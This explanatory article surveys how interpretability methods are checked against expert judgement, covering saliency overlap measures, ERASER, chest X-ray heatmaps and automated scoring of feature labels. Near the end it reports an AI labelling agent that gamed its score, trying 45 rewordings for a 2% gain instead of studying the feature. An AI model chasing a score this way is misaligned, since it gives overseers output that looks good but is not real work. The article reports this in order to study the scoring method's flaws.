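# Agreement with Expert Judgement as a Test of Interpretability Methods

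## What does it mean to check an interpretability method against experts?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. An interpretability method produces a human-readable account, called an explanation, of how a model computes its output. Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that its explanations are good, often by reporting how well they agree with experts. For example, a heatmap might cover the part of an X-ray that a radiologist would have circled, or the description of a model component might match what specialists had already concluded about it.

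Such methods are needed because of how neural networks are made. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Explanations take several forms. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its supposed importance to the output. Other methods attach a short text label to a single neuron or to a feature, which is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers take to stand for one concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a small number of active features. A circuit description assigns a role to each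 component in a group that researchers believe carries out one task together. Still other methods produce a written account of why the model answered as it did.

If a model reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray, an evaluator can check the prediction against the patient's diagnosis, and many such checks give an accuracy score. An explanation of that prediction can't be scored this way because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, attributes the difficulty of evaluation to this general lack of ground truth, though it notes that simulated data can yield something resembling it. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same point about language models. Their decision process is not directly observable, so every test of whether an explanation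 reflects it uses a proxy and depends on the proxy's assumptions.

A network's weights and internal activity can all be read, unlike a brain's, but they can't serve as an answer key until somebody translates them into terms a person can follow, and the method is supposed to supply that translation. There may not be a single right translation either. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that equally valid explanations can differ in framing or level of abstraction. In special cases, researchers can avoid the problem by testing a method on a model whose rules they already know, such as a decision tree, and comparing the explanation with those rules. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration, list this test in *Evaluating Explainability*. But the models that people most want explained have no such readable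 rules.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

When there is no answer key, asking whether an explanation is good conflates two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing models, and researchers still use their definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity", and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, also calls plausibility "persuasiveness".

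An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added text generator, which learns from explanations that people wrote and then produces similar ones for the model's decisions. Its output will probably read well because it learned to imitate human explanations, but nothing in that training ties the text to what the model computed. Lago and colleagues describe the opposite case, a hypothetical classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this background would score badly against an outline of the tumour, but it would still correctly show how the flawed classifier works.

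Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If it does not reflect that reasoning, a convincing explanation is worse than an unconvincing one.

"Ground truth" can be an ambiguous term here. In a demonstration by Lago and colleagues, a detector searched for lesions in 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the team knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two heatmap methods with those positions. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see what each contributes, scored much higher for plausibility than Eigen CAM, which summarises the model's overall pattern of activity. The team ran separate tests to find out which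 parts of the images the detector had relied on, because the lesion positions alone couldn't show that.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful on a particular task or range of inputs, instead of looking for a single counterexample to disprove it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this graded view to written accounts of a model's internal activity.

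### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) presents a slightly older scheme that sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, has domain experts do a real task or part of one. Doctors might diagnose patients using the explanations, while the researcher measures whether their work improves, for example whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the result with a baseline, which is how much explanations produced by other people help with the same task. These studies take a great deal of expert time.

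Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay participants can do it and the researcher can afford to recruit more of them. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

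Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a stand-in for quality, on the assumption that people follow shallower trees more easily. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this approach is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated.

A claim that experts validated a method could describe any of the three levels in the scheme. At the most demanding level, experts do their own job with the help of the explanation, and the evaluation measures how well they do it. A radiologist who only scores heatmaps from 1 to 5 is doing something much closer to the simplified tasks. If a program compares heatmaps with outlines that radiologists drew years earlier, no person takes part in the evaluation, and the outlines serve as a formal stand-in. Even the most demanding level doesn't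 test everything, since Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations can improve people's performance without being faithful.

### Four comparisons under one name

Authors use "agreement with experts" for at least four different comparisons.

In one of them, experts mark the parts of an input that matter to them, and a program measures how much the model's highlighted region overlaps with the marks. Lago and colleagues call a heatmap for pneumonia plausible if it covers the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. For HateXplain, a text benchmark described in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, annotators highlighted the words that justified their own decisions, and researchers treat those words as the correct explanation. The people who make the marks don't need to see an explanation from the model.

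With ratings, the expert instead reads the explanation first and then scores it. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently rated how plausible they found interpretations of individual features, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a pass. Raters may therefore score a well-written explanation highly even if they would not have come up with it themselves.

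A third comparison uses findings that experts have already published. Haklay and colleagues gave an AI agent the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and tested whether its description of each component's role matched that of the human researchers. Unlike a radiologist's outline, the reference judgement here is a conclusion about the model itself, supported by experiments.

The last comparison is between an automated judge and expert judges. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that assesses interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. This figure measures the agent's agreement with experts, not the quality of the research, because the agent and the experts also agree when they both reject an explanation. The agent found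 at least one failure of reproducibility in over 90% of the projects.

One comparison often depends on another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a language model to score an agent's descriptions of circuit components against reference descriptions, then has two people score a subset of 17 components to check the language model's scoring. The study therefore produces separate numbers for the quality of the descriptions and the reliability of the scorer. A reader who mistakes the scorer's agreement with people for a measure of the descriptions' quality may overrate an agent that explained very little. Haklay and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5, to match descriptions, so their comparison with published findings depends on an automated judge.

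### Two kinds of expert

A radiologist and an interpretability researcher are both experts, but they know different things.

The radiologist is a domain expert, meaning someone who knows the task. She can say whether a highlighted region is where signs of disease would appear and whether an explanation would help her with a patient. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish whether an explanation helps in this way. Lay people are poor substitutes when the task requires special knowledge. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, gives the example of a model that recognises bullmastiffs. Participants who know little about dogs may give a high score to an explanation that highlights features common to all dogs and misses the ones that distinguish the breed. The radiologist, however, has no special knowledge of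 what the network did with the pixels.

An interpretability researcher knows how the model is built and how to experiment on it. Haklay and colleagues describe the work as finding patterns across large volumes of experimental results, forming hypotheses and testing them with targeted inputs. The researcher can therefore judge whether a description fits the evidence, whether an experiment supports the claim drawn from it, and whether a component still behaves as described on new inputs. Those judgements take time. In the study by Bai and colleagues, experts spent an average of 2.2 hours per project rerunning code and testing whether findings generalised. A researcher who only reads a feature's label and finds it sensible uses very little of that expertise. That judgement is an informed opinion about what a model might contain, and there seems little reason to give it much more weight than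 the radiologist's opinion of a heatmap.

Developers and clinicians also want different things from an explanation. Lago and colleagues say that developers look for causes they can act on. For example, if developers learn that a model is biased against some group because the training data were unbalanced, they know to collect more data. Clinicians want to know whether to rely on the output.

The choice of raters can change the result. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports ratings on five-point scales from people at three levels of expertise. For one of the two systems in the study, beginners gave the explanations an average of 4.29 for correctness and experts gave 3.63. Beginners also gave higher ratings for faithfulness, defined as whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour, at 4.19 against 3.87. It is unclear what either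 group based its faithfulness ratings on, since reading an explanation does not reveal what the model computed.

### Why the criterion appeals

Checking a method against experts is appealing partly because the result is easy to understand. A reader who knows nothing about neural networks can follow the claim that a method and a panel of radiologists picked out the same region in most cases, whereas the result of an experiment on a model's internal activity takes some explaining.

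A better reason to check against experts is that explanations are for people, so one that nobody can read has failed whatever its other merits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* considers a setup in which one network describes internal activity and a second reconstructs that activity from the description. The two networks could settle on a private code of nonsense syllables that allows successful reconstruction but means nothing to a human reader. Only a test that involves human readers, or something modelled on them, would catch this. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that much evaluation rests on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", but they grant that such notions of interpretability are reasonable as a first test, because they have face validity with the right test subjects, human beings.

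According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, human evaluation is based on the premise that users will more readily accept a method whose explanations fit what they already know. The review also raises the question of whether explanations should conform to human intuition at all.

Agreement is easy to state, and an existing set of expert marks can be used to test any number of later methods. But new expert judgements are slow and expensive to collect, which is one reason researchers build automated judges. Lago and colleagues try to save time and money by fixing an order of tests: consistency across similar inputs, then plausibility, then fidelity, and only after that a study with clinicians. In their own example, the classifier relies on patient information in the background. If the order were followed strictly, a method that correctly exposed this flaw would do badly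 on plausibility and might go no further, although its heatmap is the one the developer most needs to see.

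## How are highlighted inputs compared with what experts mark?

Experts first mark the relevant words or image regions. To put the saliency map into the same form, researchers choose a threshold and keep only the words or pixels that score above it. A program then measures how well the two selections match.

No single threshold is standard. For X-rays, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used Otsu's method, which searches for the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. It then repeated the analysis with the cut-off that gave the best overlap on a separate set of images, and found similar results. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), which presents measures for comparing saliency maps with human annotations, varied the rule by method. For one method it kept pixels scoring more than one standard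 deviation above the mean, and for another it kept the five image patches that contributed most to the prediction. For text, it added words in order of importance until the model could make its prediction confidently from those words alone.

### Four measures

Let G be the set of words or pixels that the expert marked and S the set that the method highlighted.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union, |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing.

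Token-level F1 is common for text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that the expert also marked, and recall is the share of the expert's tokens that the method highlighted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank maps in the same order, but F1 is higher whenever the overlap is partial. An F1 of 0.67 in one paper and an IoU of 0.50 in another may therefore reflect the same degree of overlap.

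The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a single threshold. The researcher lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall each time, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. The area is large when the method ranks the expert's tokens near the top.

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point on the map. The point counts as a hit if it lies inside the expert's region, and the hit rate is the share of images with a hit.

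The words a saliency method highlights can differ from those an expert marks. Suppose a model classifies the review "The plot drags badly but the acting is simply superb" as positive, and an expert marks the last four words as the reason. A saliency method might score "superb" at 0.90, "acting" at 0.40, "drags" at 0.35, "simply" at 0.30, "badly" at 0.25 and "is" at 0.20, with the other four words at 0.15 or less.

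| Threshold | Highlighted words | Precision | Recall | IoU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | superb | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.28 | superb, acting, drags, simply | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.18 | superb, acting, drags, simply, badly, is | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0 | all ten words | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The map scores a hit in the pointing game because its highest-scoring word, "superb", is among the marked words, and its AUPRC is about 0.85. But its IoU at the strictest threshold is only 0.25, below the 0.40 from highlighting the entire review. If the score for "drags" rises to 0.95, the map misses in the pointing game, even though the highlighted words at a threshold of 0.28 stay the same and the IoU stays at 0.60.

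Saporta and colleagues show an X-ray with fluid around the lung on which the heatmap barely overlaps the reference outline (IoU 0.078), although the heatmap's hottest point is inside the outline. On another X-ray, a radiologist's outline overlaps the reference outline well (IoU 0.682), but the point meant to best represent the abnormality is outside the reference outline.

### What the experts mark

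The instructions to annotators can change the score just as much. Suppose the expert in the example had been told to mark only as much as a reader needs to reach the verdict, and so had marked only "superb". With the same saliency map, the IoU would rise from 0.25 to 1 at a threshold of 0.50 and fall from 0.60 to 0.25 at a threshold of 0.28.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave this distinction its usual names. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English text datasets in which people marked the passages, called rationales, that support the correct answer. A sufficient rationale contains enough evidence to make the decision, while a comprehensive one contains all the evidence. Most annotators had supplied sufficient rationales, which makes some scores hard to interpret. If a film review contains five negative sentences and the annotator marked only two, a method that highlights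 the other three gets no credit for them. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for at least part of the test data in three datasets, and they regard recall as a direct measure of completeness only where such marks exist.

Some instructions are more specific. In e-SNLI, one of the seven datasets, annotators marked the words that showed how two sentences were related. When the first sentence implied the second, they had to mark at least one word in the first. When the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, they could mark words only in the second. A saliency map that highlights words in the first sentence of such a pair therefore loses precision, even if the model relied on those words.

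With images, the reference is often an outline of an object, which is neither kind of rationale. Boggust and colleagues used rectangles annotators drew around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one photograph, the model correctly predicted "tractor", and the saliency map covered mainly the tyre, while the rectangle enclosed the whole vehicle. People can also recognise a tractor from part of it. The rectangle marks where the tractor is, so a low overlap with it doesn't show that the model and a person would use different evidence.

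It also matters who did the marking. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues hired some annotators through the online platforms Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and members of the team annotated samples from other datasets themselves. Doctors supplied the exhaustive marks for Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles on clinical trials, so its marks are the most clearly expert of the seven datasets. It is also the only one without a figure for human agreement, because each article has only one set of doctors' marks. The team expects that doctors would agree closely.

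### Early results on text

For the other six datasets, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well individual annotators matched the reference marks. The average token-level F1 ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On three datasets the reference was a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, so these figures probably overstate how well two people working separately would agree.

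One baseline used BERT, a 2018 language model, first to select sentences and then to answer from those sentences alone. Its token-level F1 was 0.81 on FEVER, close to the human score. On BoolQ it scored 0.13 and on film reviews 0.15, where annotators had scored 0.62 and 0.80. Part of the gap on film reviews may exist because the annotators marked short phrases, while the model could select only whole sentences.

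The choice of measure changed which model scored higher in a comparison by DeYoung and colleagues. They tested two versions of a model that selects individual words, one trained with human rationales and one without. Besides token-level F1, they used a second score that counts a highlighted passage as correct if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5. On film reviews, the version trained with rationales did better on this second score (0.124 against 0.012) but worse on token-level F1 (0.285 against 0.322).

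All of these models select text outright. For models that read the whole input, the team scored each token in three ways and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Attention uses the weights the network applies when combining information from different tokens. Gradients measure how much a tiny change to each token would change the output. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The team also gave tokens random scores for comparison.

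| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

A random ordering of tokens has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of tokens that annotators marked. This share is tiny in Evidence Inference, whose articles average 4,761 tokens, and large in CoS-E, whose questions average 28. So an AUPRC of 0.51 is a strong result on Evidence Inference, while 0.59 on CoS-E is slightly worse than random.

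ERASER also includes a test that doesn't use the human marks. It removes the highlighted tokens and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. (The paper calls this "comprehensiveness", but it is unrelated to comprehensive rationales.) On film reviews, removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention, even though attention agreed better with the human marks.

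### Heatmaps and radiologists

Saporta and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in medicine, using X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. They evaluated seven saliency methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the point that best represented each one. The second group's agreement with the first served as a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

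The best combination was Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of a network, applied to the DenseNet121 network. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average IoU across the ten findings was 26.6% below that of the second group of radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The largest gap was for lung lesions, where the heatmaps' IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'.

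The radiologists had some advantage over the model because they knew which findings were present before they drew anything, while the model had to detect them. To allow for this, the team calculated the reported gap using only images on which the model had correctly detected the finding.

The radiologists' own IoU scores were modest, with the highest average for any finding being 0.720, for an enlarged heart. Saporta and colleagues point out that most people would outline a cat or a stop sign in much the same way, whereas radiologists use discretion in deciding where a diseased area ends, and their training differs between institutions. An IoU of 0.6 on such images could be close to the best any method could achieve. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9 for four of the ten findings, which suggests that they often agreed on the location even when their outlines differed.

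For two findings, the heatmaps had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists. Their IoU was 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. This means the heatmaps overlapped more with the outlines of two particular radiologists than other radiologists' outlines did. It does not show that the heatmaps located consolidation better than a radiologist can. On hit rate, the heatmaps were not significantly ahead for any finding and were significantly behind for seven of the ten. The team recommends reporting both measures.

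Much of the shortfall was due to the shape of the target, since heatmaps did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings. Grad-CAM's map is only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so it can't trace a thin tube. The model detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (where 1 is perfect), but the heatmaps had an average IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. A low score like this could also mean that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and overlap alone can't distinguish this from a poor saliency method.

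### What a low overlap can mean

A single IoU also doesn't show how the two regions differ. Boggust and colleagues give two small examples with an IoU of 0.5. In one, the saliency region lies entirely inside the human region and covers half of it. In the other, it contains the whole human region and an equal area outside it. They distinguish the two using ground truth coverage (the same calculation as recall) and saliency coverage (the same as precision). Combining these measures with whether the model's prediction was correct gives eight patterns.

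| How the regions compare | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Close match (high IoU) | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Saliency covers only part of the human region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Saliency covers the human region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Little or no overlap (low IoU) | Sufficient context | Distractor |

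The team tried the scheme with a dermatologist, who spent half an hour with a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The scheme compared the model's saliency region with an outline of each lesion. In some images the region extended into the surrounding skin, which lowered the overlap, but the dermatologist found these cases interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge of a lesion. In other low-overlap images, the model had relied on artefacts that appeared only in the benign photographs. After seeing how many such cases there were, the dermatologist said "I would discard the model." Both groups of images had saliency outside the outline, but only the second counted against the model, and telling them apart required medical knowledge.

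In a second session, a machine-learning researcher used the scheme on a set of beer reviews to examine a saliency method they had helped develop. The researcher looked through the reviews with no overlap and found some whose human annotations were incomplete or wrong, a problem the original manual analysis had not turned up. The two sessions had one person each, so they illustrate how the measures can help but don't establish how often they do. Boggust and colleagues also use agreement for a different purpose from Saporta and colleagues. They take the saliency map as given to look for faults in the model, and treat the accuracy of saliency methods as a separate question.

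### Trivial answers that score well

In the worked example, highlighting the whole review beat a sensible but cautious map. Something similar happened in *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), which covers six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. *The FIX Benchmark* argues that an importance score for a single pixel means little to a surgeon, who thinks in terms of organs. It therefore tests an earlier step than the studies above, evaluating methods that sort pixels or words into larger groups by whether experts would recognise the groups.

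The FIX score gives each pixel or word the average quality of the groups that contain it, then averages these values over the whole input. Where experts have drawn regions, a group's quality is its IoU with the best-matching region. In images of gallbladder surgery, for example, surgeons outlined the organs. Where experts have not drawn regions, FIX measures quality with a formula developed with their help. On maps of matter in the universe, a group scores well if it consists purely of dense clusters or purely of empty voids.

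One of the baselines puts the entire input into a single group. On the surgery images, it agreed with surgeons' marks better than any other method in the test, scoring 0.469, compared with 0.368 for SAM, a general-purpose image segmentation model, and 0.109 for randomly chosen groups. The IoU between a whole image and one organ is the organ's share of the image, so the baseline scored well because the largest outlined organ filled nearly half of the average image. Its group is still no use to a surgeon, because it doesn't separate any part of the image from the rest.

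The same baseline also scored highest on a dataset of emotional Reddit comments, at 0.960. Single words scored lowest there, at 0.577, although the paper's discussion describes them as the best-aligned features for both of its text datasets. On the cosmology maps, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method 0.562. These numbers fit Jin and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. But on at least three of the six datasets, the score hardly distinguishes a good grouping from a trivial one.

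Expert involvement also varied within the FIX benchmark. The team couldn't find a chest X-ray dataset with both diagnoses and outlines of the anatomy, so they used a pretrained model to outline 14 structures. A high score on that part of FIX shows agreement with another model's outlines of structures such as the lungs and heart.

### More recent studies

Language models have begun to replace human annotators. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) used GPT-4 to rank the words in short texts by their contribution to a classification, and treated its rankings as the expert reference. To justify this, the paper compared GPT-4's rankings with those of one language-processing researcher on samples of 74 to 86 texts. The rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 means identical order.

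Lu and Ma then compared six explanation methods with GPT-4's rankings. The correlations across the full rankings were weak, but on two of the datasets, LIME and Shapley values (a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words) shared more than 60% of their four most important words with GPT-4. That overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because the texts in those datasets averaged only seven to nine words. Two random selections of four words from an eight-word sentence would share half of them on average.

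In a 2025 medical demonstration, Lago and colleagues still used IoU to measure plausibility, but without thresholding the heatmap. They drew a square centred on the heatmap's hottest area and compared it with a square around the lesion. The result depends on how far apart the two squares are, as in a pointing game with partial credit for near misses, and is unaffected by how widely the rest of the heatmap spreads. Because the mammograms were synthetic, the team also avoided the disagreement between radiologists that limited scores in the chest X-ray study, but this meant that the reference included no radiologist's judgement.

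Overlap measures apply to a shrinking share of the work on language models. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the size and generality of these models make standard attribution methods difficult to apply directly. Alongside adapted versions of LIME and Shapley values, the survey covers written reasoning steps, tests of what a model's internal representations contain, and circuits. The last three don't highlight any part of the input, so their overlap with an expert's marks can't be measured.

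## How are descriptions of neurons and features checked against human judgement?

Researchers check a text label for a neuron or feature by testing how well it predicts activation, a number that shows how strongly the neuron or feature responds to each token the model reads. A good label should be enough for a person to tell which new texts will produce high activations. Researchers use this test because a label doesn't highlight any part of an input that they could compare with an expert's marks.

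One layer of a model can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. A program runs a large collection of text through the model and records where each feature activates. One language model, the explainer, takes some of the activating passages and writes a label, such as "month names in temporal contexts". A second, the scorer, uses only the label to predict activations on new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

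No person takes part in this procedure, so it is functionally grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. The score can substitute for human judgement only if the scorer uses labels much as a person would. To check this, researchers have asked people to write labels for the same features, to do tasks like the scorer's, or to take the scorer's place.

### Labels for every neuron in GPT-2

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. One label, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 also scored the labels through a task called simulation. Given a label, it estimated the neuron's activation at each token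 of a text, and the score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

In a summary, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Bau Lab's notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for one layer.

Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. Larger models simulated neurons better, but Bau Lab notes that they had not reached human performance when people evaluated them. A low score could therefore mean that the explanation was bad, that GPT-4 had simulated the neuron poorly from a good explanation, or that the neuron had no pattern a short explanation could describe.

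Even a high-scoring label described only which texts went with high activations, and OpenAI warned that this correlation might fail on unfamiliar text. The label did not describe the neuron's effect on the model's output. A neuron that activates on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for a version of GPT-2 in two ways. It checked whether neurons activated on all the texts that fitted the label and no others, and it intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the concept to the output. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concept to the output.

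### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to estimate a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from the research group EleutherAI, introduced two tests that need less compute, in which the scorer gives yes-or-no answers.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a short passage, then decides whether the feature activates anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the scorer reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI's instructions to the scorer include a label about American football positions, specifically the tight end. A mark on "tight end" in a sentence about Rob Gronkowski is correct, while marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches are incorrect.

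A typical test, in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Each passage is 32 tokens long. The activating passages come from ten bands of activation strength, so they include weak activations as well as strong ones. *Semantic Regexes* describes fuzzing as a stricter test, because the label has to match the place in the passage where the feature activates.

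The choice of non-activating passages affects which mistakes in a label lower its score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, while "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", and none of the 50 random passages contains "stop" at all. A scorer that applies the labels perfectly will get 100% with the broad label and 80% with the narrow one. The broad label is wrong about every passage in which "stop" follows some other word, but it scores as well as the correct label because the test includes no such passages.

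### When experts write the labels

In a project for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) that began in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic feature labels with labels written by interpretability researchers. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The automatic labels came from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring labels, which Parkhamchuk and Payne describe as the current standard.

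Delphi's labels for 50 features were first read and judged by four criteria. A label should cover most of a feature's activations in one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. By these criteria, 19 labels (38%) failed.

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive: too broad or too narrow | 7 | A label listed many tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
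| Described inputs when the feature was really about outputs | 7 | The feature anticipated that the next token would relate to applications |
| False | 2 | A label said "short substrings", but the feature activated on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unreadable | 3 | A label used 89 words for a pattern that 14 words could describe |

Parkhamchuk and Payne set and applied the criteria themselves, so the 38% depends on how strict they were. The three unreadable labels, for example, were technically correct.

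They then built an AI agent to fix these failures. It could write texts to test a hypothesis about a feature, inspect weaker activations, and amplify or suppress the feature while Gemma generated text. Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responded to nouns about television. The experts had similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting features. The team scored labels from Delphi, the agent and the experts on 27 features.

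| Measure | Experts' labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Overall average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won (of 27) | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding score converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then tests whether the label is closer to the activating passages than to the others.

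The summary at the top of the post reports 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score and the other two are overall averages. The experts averaged 67.6% overall, so they trailed Delphi by 16 points rather than 26. On detection alone, they trailed by 27 points.

For one feature, the more careful label scored worse. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label, which specified "so" or "thus" in the phrases "so far" and "thus far" and also "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts' label, so a scorer that applied both correctly would have accepted at least as many activating passages with the experts' label. It would have accepted few extra random passages, because these seldom contain "thus far" or "to date". Most of the difference must therefore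 come from how the scorer handled the longer label. The label's wording about individual tokens may have interfered with the scorer's task of judging whole passages.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the scoring penalised their accuracy. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the top ones and look much noisier. Experts who consider these weaker activations add qualifications to their labels, which are hard for the scorer to apply. Labels about outputs are at a particular disadvantage because both tests cover only inputs. For the feature that anticipated words about applications, the experts' label described that anticipation and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described input patterns and scored 85.5%.

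The agent's behaviour also supports this reading. As the team revised the agent's instructions, the agent drifted towards labels in Delphi's style because those scored well. In one run it tried 45 rewordings for a 2% improvement without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the full agent. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote all the automatic labels and scored every label, so the automatic labels may have suited the scorer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On the embedding score, which doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule, the experts' labels were less than two points behind.

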